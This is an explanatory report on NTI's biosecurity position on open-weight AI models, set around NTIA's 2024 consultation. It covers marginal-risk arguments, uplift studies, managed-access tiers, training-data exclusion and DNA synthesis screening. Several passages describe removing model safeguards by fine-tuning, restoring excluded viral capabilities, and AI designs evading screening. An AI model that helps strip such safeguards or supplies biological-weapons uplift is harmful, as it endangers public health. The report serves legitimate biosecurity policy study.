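# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity comment to NTIA on open-weight AI models

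## The 2024 consultation and NTI's part in it

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public what the government should do, if anything, about powerful AI models that anyone can download. NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy and works mostly on broadband access and radio spectrum. Biological weapons are outside its usual work, but some researchers feared that a freely available model could help a person without scientific training make one. The consultation therefore mattered to biosecurity organizations, including NTI | bio, the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

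### Weights and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces from an input, such as a typed question. The model acquires them in training, from a very large number of examples. Meta's Llama 2 70B is named for its roughly 70 billion weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run and modify. In December 2023, for example, the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a decentralized file-sharing protocol. After such a release, the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. A developer can instead keep the weights to itself and offer access through a website or programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Intermediate options include giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for problems before each new step.

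Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the report that closed the consultation in July 2024, gives the example of training a model on text in a language missing from its original data. Fine-tuning typically takes much less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to grow. People can also use fine-tuning for harmful purposes, such as removing a model's safeguards.

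Llama 2 and ChatGPT are language models, which learn mainly from text. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design sequences, structures or functions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold. Evo, which the Arc Institute in California announced on February 27, 2024, works on DNA, from single molecules to whole genomes. Academic laboratories develop most of these tools. In a comment that NTIA quoted, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, said that life scientists tend to share such resources openly and that many lack the time and money to run a tool behind a controlled interface.

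Much of the argument in the consultation was about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology such as search engines. Publishing a model's weights adds no marginal risk from a fact about a pathogen that already appears on the first page of search results. But if the model can help a novice past a problem that no book or website solves, and closed models of equal ability refuse to help, then publishing its weights does add some risk.

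Commenters with different concerns accepted this way of counting risk. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, asked for it, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which was concerned about biological misuse, agreed that it was important. NTIA's report turned the idea into a test under which a risk is marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology (including AI models too small or too narrow to fall under the consultation), and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. The last condition is there because restrictions do little about weights already in circulation and work best on future models. The test is strict, and NTIA acknowledged that current evidence makes it hard to say which risks meet it, because most research deals with models already released.

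### Executive Order 14110

The consultation originated in Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence," which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 concerns dual-use foundation models "for which the model weights are widely available." It required NTIA, on behalf of the Secretary of Commerce and after consulting the State Department, to gather views from industry, academia, civil society and others on the risks and benefits of such models and on ways to regulate them. NTIA then had to send the President a report with recommendations. The section placed no duty on the companies that make the models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, some months after NTIA delivered its report.

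A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first, which brought biosecurity groups into the discussion, is making it much easier for people without expertise to develop, obtain or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The others are powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. NTIA classed Mixtral 8x7B as a dual-use foundation model.

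The order's definition covers models that are harmless on release but could easily be fine-tuned into dangerous ones. It also covers models whose developers have added safeguards against dangerous use. But the size requirement excludes most biological design tools. Evo, for example, has about 7 billion parameters. A tool that handles only DNA might also fail the breadth requirement. The order therefore named biological weapons as a leading concern, but its definition excluded many models built specifically for biology, a mismatch that NTIA had to deal with in its report.

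### What NTIA asked

On February 21, NTIA (2024) announced its request for comment, which it published in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on February 26. Comments were due thirty days later, on March 27, in docket NTIA-2023-0009 on Regulations.gov, where federal agencies collect and post comments.

NTIA gave more space in its request to the benefits of open weights than to the dangers. It said small businesses and universities could build on models they could never afford to train, outside experts could examine how the models work, and scientists might use them to make medical discoveries. It also mentioned misuse and the lack of monitoring, but its examples were fake intimate images and disinformation, not biological weapons. NTIA quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but ended the quotation just before the list that includes biological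 weapons, and none of its nine numbered questions mentions biology by name.

Several questions bear on it all the same:

| Question | What NTIA asked |
|---|---|
| 1d | Do some forms of access to a model offer a better balance of benefit and risk than others? |
| 2a, 2d, 2f | What risks come with open weights? Could states or other actors use them in new ways to threaten public health, among other things? Which risks are the most severe, and which the most likely? |
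| 5a–c | Which evaluations can show the risks of releasing a model's weights? What safeguards work now, and what are the prospects for better ones? |
| 5d | Can anyone regain control of weights that are already public, at what cost, and how reliably? |
| 7a | What measures can reliably keep weights from becoming widely available, or limit their use? |
| 7i, 7j | How should governments and companies decide how available a model should be? Are there people or organizations who should not have access? |
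| 8b, 8c | Is computing power a useful threshold for risk over the long term? Should the government look at models outside the order's definition? |

Question 2d comes closest to the biosecurity case. In two follow-ups, NTIA asked how the risks of open-weight models compare with those of closed models and with those of other software and information resources. It was in effect asking for an estimate of marginal risk, so a commenter who wanted to warn about biological misuse had to provide one or explain why nobody could yet.

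In Question 8, NTIA asked whether a measure like the order's cutoff of 10^26 computing operations would hold up over time. A small model trained with little computing power can still be very capable in one branch of biology, so the answer affects biological design tools more than chatbots. Commenters could raise such tools because NTIA said it was also interested in models outside the formal scope of the request. In Questions 1d and 7j, it invited proposals to give some users more access than others, an approach that biosecurity specialists often call managed access.

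NTIA counted 332 written comments and held two public events. The commenters included Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mozilla, as well as civil liberties groups, trade associations, research institutes and private individuals. Few of the commenters NTIA later cited worked mainly on biology.

### NTI | bio and the record of its comment

In *Public Comment*, their 2025 submission for NTI, Carter and Teran wrote that NTI | bio, in full Global Biological Policy and Programs, works to strengthen biosecurity and reduce the risks that come with advances in biotechnology and the life sciences. NTI | bio has followed the use of AI in those fields since 2023, when it also published a report on the subject. Carter and Teran first described the benefits, among them new medicines and vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks. They then warned that the same advances could make a deliberate or accidental release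 of a harmful agent more likely, including one that causes a global catastrophe.

It is uncertain whether NTI | bio put this view to NTIA in 2024. Web searches found no copy of a comment from it, and the Regulations.gov docket, which would settle the matter, could not be inspected. If it did file a comment, the date, signatories, length and recommendations are unknown. It is also unknown which of NTIA's questions it answered, although NTIA had asked every commenter to give the question numbers.

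In the 286 endnotes of its July report, NTIA cited comments from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, but none from NTI. This is weak, indirect evidence that NTI did not submit a comment, because NTIA cited only several dozen of the 332 commenters and could easily have left out a submission that agreed with the one from Johns Hopkins.

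An account of NTI's position has to rest, then, on documents that it wrote or signed for other purposes. The closest in date is a response to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress and had published an interim report and a paper on policy options for AI and biotechnology. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) addressed *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* to the commission on April 9, thirteen days after NTIA's deadline. NTI | bio submitted the response with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University. The four organizations commended the commission's work and made further recommendations, according to the announcement, *Leaders in biosecurity commend NSCEB Interim Report and AIxBio policy options paper*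 (2024). Because the response is a joint text with a corresponding author at Johns Hopkins, it is good evidence of what NTI was willing to endorse that spring, but weaker evidence of what NTI would have written alone or which points it would have put first.

The submission by Carter and Teran, by contrast, is NTI's own, and it ranks the organization's priorities. Checks on orders of synthetic DNA come first, followed by government evaluation of AI models, research on guardrails for biological models, and international work on both AI safety and DNA screening. But the submission dates from 2025 and was addressed to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing an AI Action Plan for President Trump. That probably explains some of its emphasis on American competitiveness. Carter and Teran were also answering a different question from the one NTIA had asked a year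 earlier, and they did not discuss open weights. Their priorities can be compared with NTIA's questions, but the link to open-weight models is an inference.

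## The argument that open weights raise biological risk

Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, set out NTI's case four months before NTIA asked for comments. They interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity and the life sciences and discussed preliminary findings at an online workshop. They did not look for a consensus, so much of the report is an account of what the experts believed and where they disagreed. Only the recommendations are the authors' own. Open weights come up in several chapters, as part of a wider discussion of how to prevent the misuse of AI in biology. Put together, those passages make an argument with four premises:

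1. Some AI models can help people cause biological harm, or soon will.
2. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor its use, and users can remove its built-in safeguards.
3. Nobody can reverse the release.
4. Precautions must therefore come before release.

Carter and colleagues stated all of these except the irreversibility of release, which they assumed in their advice. They told developers to begin evaluations before a model is widely available and to keep control of it through a programming interface. Both precautions matter more because a developer cannot take back released weights.

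Some critics of the argument accept that release is irreversible and that users can remove a model's safeguards. They dispute how much help the models give and how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a release.

### Language models and biological design tools

The argument differs for language models and biological design tools. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse by putting existing knowledge within reach of more people. Unlike a search engine, which returns documents, a chatbot can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and point out problems the beginner wouldn't know to ask about. Sandbrink argued that biological design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm. Fewer people have the expertise to use them, but they may eventually help a skilled group design agents more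 harmful than any found in nature. Carter and colleagues adapted Sandbrink's diagram of this distinction, though their experts disagreed about which tools posed the greatest risk.

The two effects can combine. A language model that operates a design tool for someone without the training would give more people access to the more dangerous capability. Sandbrink was also concerned that design tools could make biological weapons more attractive to governments by making their effects more predictable. The United States kept the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops.

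The Asia Centre for Health Security (2026) noted that many design tools need only modest computing power and open biological data to build. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Many may be harmless, but a tool's intended purpose does not reliably indicate its risk. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of tools that help vaccine developers by indicating how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. The same information could help someone design a harmful variant.

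In 2023 Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful studies of uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person compared with other resources such as the internet.

### The marginal-risk objection

On February 27, 2024, the day after NTIA's request appeared in the Federal Register, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which challenged the existing evidence and proposed a six-step method for assessing misuse. Some of the 25 worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend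 against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The biological study, by Gopal and colleagues, used a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards and showed that a language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. It did not compare the model with the internet, where much of that information is already public. Sandbrink had noticed that the same comparison was missing from an earlier one-hour exercise, in which students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to misuse.

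The method sometimes counts against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people had already fine-tuned to make sexual images of specific individuals without their consent. For biology, they concluded that the research was insufficient, which leaves the claim of biological harm unproven but is not evidence that the risk is low.

In January 2024 RAND published a red-team study, in which participants take the role of attackers to test what a technology makes possible. OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both of these early controlled studies found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main barrier.

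The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security acknowledged these results in its comment to NTIA but called current abilities a "poor proxy" for future ones. It pointed out that the experts in OpenAI's study who had GPT-4 scored better on all five measures of planning, although no difference was statistically significant. These gains are suggestive at most, because scores from the same participants tend to rise and fall together, which makes five small gains in one study much weaker evidence than gains in five separate studies. But a small study can miss a real effect, so the results do not show that the models gave no help.

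The Center's second reply was that researchers had tested too little. None of the studies had examined a model trained specifically on virology literature, or a language model combined with a design tool. The Center also knew of no published evaluation of how much a tool like Evo could add to weapons design. The null results therefore applied only to general chatbots used for planning, not to the tools that, according to Sandbrink, could do the most damage.

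The appeal to future abilities is reasonable because models were improving quickly, but a null result with current models can never count against it. Testing it requires repeated trials with newer models.

### Laboratory skill and materials

A person with a sound plan would still face barriers to carrying it out. Carter and colleagues listed funding, infrastructure, access to materials and tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people rarely write down. Many experts in laboratory bioscience told them that a malicious actor would probably need significant resources, infrastructure and several kinds of expertise to produce a pathogen. Language models also present false information convincingly, and novices are the least able to notice it.

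The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. Although its lead scientist had a PhD in virology, the cult failed to produce a biological weapon. Sandbrink thought that tailored advice from an AI laboratory assistant might have solved some of its technical problems, but noted that the cult also failed for other reasons.

How much such advice could help depends on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help little with physical skills such as pipetting. But experienced scientists can describe many undocumented adjustments to a procedure, so a model could pass them on. A model might also combine knowledge that is normally spread among specialists in several fields. Even if laboratory work only seems easier, more people may attempt it, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds.

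Carter and colleagues also considered people trained in one branch of biology who want to work in another. These people could find the information without a model, though perhaps more slowly. The barriers that stop a novice are lower for them because they may already have laboratory experience and can recognize more of a model's errors.

Design tools face the same physical limits. In 2023 experts told Carter and colleagues that in the tasks protein design tools did best, 20 to 50 percent of designs worked, and that users had to run experiments to find out which ones. A whole pathogen is far more complex than a protein. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists had the genome of SARS-CoV-2 but could not predict from it how easily the virus would spread.

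The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered that these barriers were falling, because machines could do a growing share of laboratory work and researchers could rent some of those machines remotely. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments without human direction. But the experts NTI consulted said remote laboratories could automate only specific workflows, not the range of tasks a human researcher does. They thought systems able to design, test and retrain in a continuous cycle might remove the need for laboratory expertise within two to five years.

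### Trials and assessments since 2025

The same survey summarizes three recent studies of uplift among people without expertise. In a randomized controlled trial, access to language models made no statistically significant difference to how well novices performed hands-on laboratory tasks. In another, participants with a model completed more of their laboratory objectives, but the study lacked the statistical power to rule out chance. The third found substantial uplift on biology tasks done on a computer.

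These results fit the objection about laboratory skill fairly well. They weaken the claim that a chatbot can turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker, but strengthen the claim that models give real help with the parts of biology that need no laboratory. They also become outdated quickly, since NTI treated the randomized trial as evidence about the situation in mid-2025 and described the models released in April 2026 as a step change in capability.

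Two of those models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to NTI, both companies concluded that their model could give meaningful uplift to users with some technical background, but not expert-level help with developing a novel catastrophic weapon. These findings are the best recent support for the premise that models can help with biological harm. They concern the partly trained people Carter and colleagues described in 2023, whereas the three uplift studies concerned non-experts. But the findings come from the developers' own evaluations, and a controlled trial with partly trained users would be better evidence.

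Scores on written tests are harder to interpret. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind a widely cited virology test for AI models, acknowledged in its *2025 in Review* that nobody yet knows how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. NTI considered uplift studies substantially more informative because they measure what people can do with a model's help.

Biological design tools have become faster and more accessible, but they are still weak in the abilities that would matter most for designing a pathogen. The newest version of RFdiffusion, an open-source protein design tool from the University of Washington, is about ten times faster than the previous one, and AI coding agents have made such tools easier for non-specialists to run. But NTI also reported that biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations and to handle cases unlike their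 training data. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran named poor data and the complexity of biology among the remaining constraints.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview are closed models, so their developers' findings are relevant to open weights only if open models reach the same level. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag between closed and open models. In late 2026 the best open-weight language models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. With so short a lag, there is little warning between the discovery of an ability in a closed model and its appearance in an open one. This supports the argument of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had cited the progress of closed models as a reason to prepare for more capable open ones.

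The lag may not stay short. NTI noted in spring 2026 that the Chinese company Alibaba might be moving from open to closed releases. In biology, some of the most capable new tools depend on private data. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, attributed large gains in its latest system to proprietary data and methods, and it does not give outsiders access.

### Safeguards, monitoring and recall

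Critics have disputed the premises about control after release much less. Kapoor and colleagues, who found the biological evidence insufficient, listed weak monitoring and the inability to withdraw a model among the distinctive properties of open models. They noted that specialized hosting services know which models they run and could help with some monitoring, but this would not cover people who run a model on their own computers.

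According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Gopal and colleagues spent only $200 on computing to remove the virology safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model. Users can also add abilities that a developer deliberately left out. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The Center argued that a developer's decision to leave out a capability is "far from final" when the weights are public, but it did not report that the altered model was dangerous.

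Closed models are not secure either, which gives the objection from marginal risk some force. Kapoor and colleagues noted that users can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the developer lets them fine-tune it, and they warned against assuming that closed releases are safe. Events in 2026 support their warning. SecureBio was uncertain how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners because of its cybersecurity abilities, and reports of unauthorized access followed within days. Still, a company that hosts its model can repair a weak safeguard or block an account, whereas a company that has released the weights can improve only its next release.

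Many design tools have no safeguards to remove. Carter and colleagues found that built-in protections for them were still lacking in 2023, and the Asia Centre for Health Security noted that existing safety rules rely on refusals and content filters designed for language models. For these tools, the case against open release is mainly that developers can no longer monitor how they are used or recall them.

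A mistaken release does more harm because open weights can't be recalled. A harmless model can safely stay public forever, and newer models soon overtake most old ones. But a model can become more dangerous after release, as people fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Sandbrink therefore wanted evaluators to test modified versions of a model as well as the one its developer intended to publish.

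### Acting before release

Nearly all the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to evaluate models before making them widely available. But they had little confidence that evaluators would find every misuse in advance, so a few suggested also monitoring models after release. A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its chance to catch misuse this way, so the evaluation before release has to be better.

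Kapoor and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. They wanted governments to fund independent research and to consider further measures only if it showed a significant marginal risk. Rules made too early could burden open developers and sacrifice benefits, including research that closed models do not permit and outside scrutiny of models. But their method, as they acknowledged, provides no way to weigh those benefits against the risks, and it cannot account for unforeseen dangers. Waiting is also risky because the proof might arrive after a dangerous model is public, when no rule could recall it.

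The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a position in between. It asked for narrow measures, prepared in advance, against models that could substantially help someone create a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic or bring back an extinct one. It did not ask the government to restrict any model in 2024. The measures would not affect most open models, which partly addresses the concern about burdens. But the plan works only if evaluators can recognize a dangerous model before its release.

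Support for testing of this kind has continued. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists secure facilities for evaluating open-weight and specialized biological models before deployment. But several experts told NTI in 2026 that researchers had produced many evaluations without first settling how much risk is acceptable. A developer can measure a model's biological abilities carefully and still have no agreed standard for deciding whether to publish the weights.

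## The safeguards NTI proposes

Between April 2024 and January 2026, NTI issued, alone or jointly, three documents that propose safeguards for biological AI. In the first, the joint response to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, Hopkins and colleagues asked for new legal duties. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) suggested pilot projects for safeguards that mostly did not exist yet. In January 2026 NTI published its framework for managed access, which Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for the scientists who build biological design tools and the organizations that fund or host them.

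In all three documents, the strictest measures apply only to the riskiest tools, and most work in biology continues as before. The proposals differ mainly in who would act. In April 2024 the four organizations wanted Congress to make evaluation and synthesis screening mandatory, but asked only for an assessment of possible strategies for controlling access to design tools. By 2026 NTI had a detailed but voluntary plan for access, in which governments might later offer incentives. This does not show that NTI had given up on legal requirements, because the documents had different readers and the first had three other sponsors. In 2025 Carter and Teran still wanted the government to keep and improve its requirements for synthesis screening.

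### Evaluation before release

Hopkins and colleagues wanted developers of models with significant dual-use risks to test them before deployment. A federal agency would audit the models and tell Congress what powers it needed to act on a bad result, since it was unclear whether any agency could conduct such audits or act on them. At a minimum, the tests would check whether a model could help create pandemic pathogens or bring back extinct ones. Most tools would need only a quick assessment.

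The four organizations also wanted the government to review risky projects before they were funded or began. By the time scientists publish, they have often shared the dangerous information with collaborators without much security. Journals do not want to make such decisions themselves and have also asked governments to make them earlier.

An evaluation can stop a dangerous release, but it requires a reliable test and can't protect a model whose weights are already public. In November 2024, Carter and colleagues reported that researchers had studied the risks of large language models much more than those of design tools. It was still unclear which kinds of people could use design tools effectively, or how easily they could turn a design into a physical organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published a detailed rubric in September 2025, but NTI wrote four months later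 that the field still had no established method for assigning risk levels.

A full assessment requires knowing how people develop biological weapons and who might try, and few academic laboratories have that knowledge. NTI therefore offers developers a simpler procedure. They compare their tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, then consider three factors that raise the risk: new experimental data, designs unlike any already documented, and the ability to work across many organisms.

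### Managed access

A developer can withhold a model's code, its training data or its weights. Withholding only the weights may not be enough, because anyone with the code, the data and sufficient computing power can train an equivalent model. A developer that hosts the model instead can look for unusual patterns of use, screen requests and refuse some of them. For this reason NTI sets lower requirements for using a hosted tool than for obtaining a copy:

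| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

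The framework permits open weights only at level 1. NTI's example of a level 2 tool is a model trained on diverse protein or genomic sequences that works across many forms of life but has no experimental validation. Much of that description fits Evo, whose weights are public. Developers who followed the framework would therefore have to change how they release some ordinary research models, as well as the few most dangerous ones.

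Suppose a university laboratory builds a tool that redesigns adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Some patients are already immune to these viruses, so the laboratory wants variants that evade the immune response. The same ability would be dangerous in a harmful virus, which is a reason to assign a higher risk level, but the tool is unlikely to work on other viruses. NTI places a model of this kind at level 3. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments would be at level 4.

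A doctoral student elsewhere wants to use the tool on the laboratory's server. The laboratory automatically checks the student's email address or phone number and confirms that the student belongs to a university or another relevant group. The student does not have to give a reason for using the tool.

A gene therapy company wants the weights so that it can fine-tune the tool on its own data. The laboratory makes the same checks, then verifies the applicant's identity more carefully, perhaps by video call or with a government ID. It looks for publications or other signs that the applicant is part of the scientific community, and asks why the company needs the tool. The applicant must complete a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists. The company also signs a license that forbids sharing the model.

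An anonymous user gets neither kind of access. If the tool were at level 4, the student would have to pass the checks the company faced just to use the server. The company would have to document a specific project, for example with a grant, and the laboratory might call someone else at the company who knew the plans. A journal's reviewer could also obtain the weights, because NTI wants hosts to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

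NTI gives no formula for combining the risk factors, so another laboratory might put the same tool at level 2, where anyone could use the hosted version. The checks also depend on good-faith judgment. They are lighter than the checks DNA providers make when an order resembles part of a pathogen, which often include getting written approval from an institution's biosafety officer. NTI's reason is that a design tool supplies only information, while a DNA provider supplies physical material.

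Stricter checks could exclude legitimate scientists. People at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in the Global South, may find it harder to prove their legitimacy, so several of the experts NTI interviewed wanted flexible criteria. One also warned that some scientists might refuse to identify themselves because they fear their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

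### Academic openness and the cost of hosting

Many academic developers object to access controls because open code lets other scientists reproduce results and fix errors. When *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without requiring Google DeepMind to release the code, protein designers protested, and the company promised to release the code and weights. According to NTI, anyone can now use a version of the model on DeepMind's server, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. A field with strong norms of openness has accepted some limits on access, although in this case a wealthy company pays for the server.

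University laboratories usually cannot afford to do the same. Carter and colleagues noted in 2024 that these laboratories get little money to maintain finished projects. Open release costs them less and keeps the tool available after the grant ends and the staff leave.

NTI proposes that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access, and pay for shared platforms that host many tools and check their users. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own tools. Hosting could also help more scientists, because a biologist who cannot program or lacks a powerful computer gets little benefit from downloadable weights.

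This answers the complaint about access well, but it solves the cost problem only if someone funds the platforms. The 2024 paper acknowledged that academic funders rarely invest in them. Journals would have to adapt too. Researchers at a US national laboratory who had restricted an epidemiological model told NTI that few journals would publish its results without open access to the model. Until funders and journals change their policies, a laboratory that follows the framework may pay more and find it harder to publish.

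### Developers who do not take part

A voluntary rule binds only those who adopt it, so restricting a tool at one laboratory achieves little if another publishes an equally capable one. Even a US law would leave foreign developers free to publish. In a comment that NTIA quoted, RAND advised anyone trying to control open models to consider which foreign actors could build equivalent models.

NTI hopes that once managed access is more common, funders, governments and others will create incentives to use it. A funder could, for example, make managed access a condition of a grant. That would influence many academic laboratories, but not developers who need neither the money nor a publication.

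Approved users can also leak a model. The developer would then have grounds for a complaint under the license but could not recover the copies. For tools at levels 3 and 4, NTI suggests that developers could keep the weights on protected computers, where approved users can use but not download them. This would make leaks less likely, though it would not stop a competitor from releasing a similar tool.

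### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can also leave data about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training. Every copy of the weights then has the same gap, and there is no filter for a user to switch off. The safeguard can still fail if the model reconstructs the missing material from related data, or if someone adds the data back by fine-tuning.

Many of the experts Carter and colleagues consulted in 2024 expected the first kind of failure, because developers build design tools to handle cases they have not seen. They also worried that removing data would make the tools worse at legitimate tasks. The developers of OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, left broad groups of protein shapes out of the training data and found that the model still predicted those shapes fairly well. This supports the experts' doubts, but the experiment concerned protein folding in general,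 not viruses. As of November 2024, nobody had tested how well Evo handled the viruses missing from its training data. Carter and colleagues proposed a direct test comparing models trained with and without data on viruses and toxins. They warned that the results could be hazardous, and one expert wanted such work done only in private or classified settings.

Tests in 2025 gave mixed results. The developers of Evo 2, the successor to Evo, excluded the same group of viruses and found that the model performed poorly on them, so exclusion worked better than many experts had expected. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) then showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral data restored some, but not all, of the missing ability, which confirms the second weakness.

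The method worked better in language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models. The models resisted extensive fine-tuning on such material much better than models with safeguards added after training, and they lost little general ability. But they could still use dangerous information that a user included in a prompt.

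Excluding data from training is therefore one of the few safeguards that can partly survive the release of weights. It should work best when the missing data is hard to obtain, but much pathogen data is already public. NTI has paid increasing attention to data that does not exist yet. In April 2024, Hopkins and colleagues called for controlled access to new datasets that could increase pandemic risk, such as data on transmissibility and immune evasion. That November, Carter and colleagues proposed a framework for managing new biological data. Under the 2026 framework, new experimental data can raise a tool's risk level, but the framework does not recommend excluding data from training.

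### Safeguards built into open models

Other technical safeguards limit what a model learns or produces. A developer can train a design tool to give useless answers to dangerous requests, or add software that compares each design with known pathogens and toxins and blocks close matches. Both methods require a description of what is dangerous, and a detailed list could help an attacker. Screening for harmful functions is harder, because scientists often cannot predict what a sequence will do.

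These safeguards work best on a hosted model, since people who hold the weights and code can remove them. As a possible remedy, Carter and colleagues described making the safeguard and the design function depend on each other, so that removing one breaks the other. Separating them would take a highly skilled person. The idea still needed research and testing in 2024, and it would not stop an expert team.

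Another proposal is to attach a signed digital record to each design, showing which tool made it, what data the user supplied and what changes the user made. Someone running an open model could leave out the record, but a DNA provider would notice that it was missing. A missing record would be informative only if most legitimate customers supplied one. Carter and colleagues also wanted a pilot project to test whether users could hide their intentions in an otherwise valid record.

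### Synthesis screening

Synthesis screening does not depend on control of the AI model, because DNA providers check customers and the sequences they order, whether a design came from a closed model, an open one or no model. Carter and Teran considered screening especially important as AI advances, because synthesis is a bottleneck between a digital design and a living organism. Hopkins and colleagues had asked for a law requiring all providers and manufacturers to screen, and all customers, federally funded or not, to buy from those that do.

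Better design tools may weaken this safeguard. Screening software checks for similarity to known threats, and a tool might produce a sequence that doesn't resemble a known threat but has the same harmful function. Microsoft researchers tested this in a study published in *Science* in 2025. They considered some of their data and software too risky to publish openly, so they worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to release them through tiered access. Carter and Teran wanted the government to update its screening framework every two years to keep up with such advances. They also wanted it to promote screening abroad, because a customer refused by a careful provider in one country could turn to a less careful one in another.

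## How NTIA's report treated biological risk

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government leave open-weight models unrestricted for the time being and watch them for signs of danger. It judged that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA used models trained on biological data as an example of what restrictions might achieve, but it also stated that no existing model gave more help with biological weapons than the internet did.

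### The marginal-risk test applied to biology

NTIA compared the risks of open-weight models with those of closed models, other technology and weights already in circulation, and counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater in all three comparisons. By this test, if a developer published a 70-billion-parameter language model that could help a novice solve problems in laboratory work with a pathogen, the risk would be marginal only if it were greater than that from each of the three.

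Publishing a model's weights is probably more dangerous than hosting the same model, because a host can moderate requests and add safety data when customers fine-tune the model, and NTIA found that these measures do not work reliably once people have the weights. But if users can bypass the hosted model's safeguards just as easily, publishing the weights adds no risk beyond that of hosting it.

The model must also be more dangerous than technology outside the order's definition, such as search engines and smaller AI models. Finally, it must be more dangerous than the large models people can already download.

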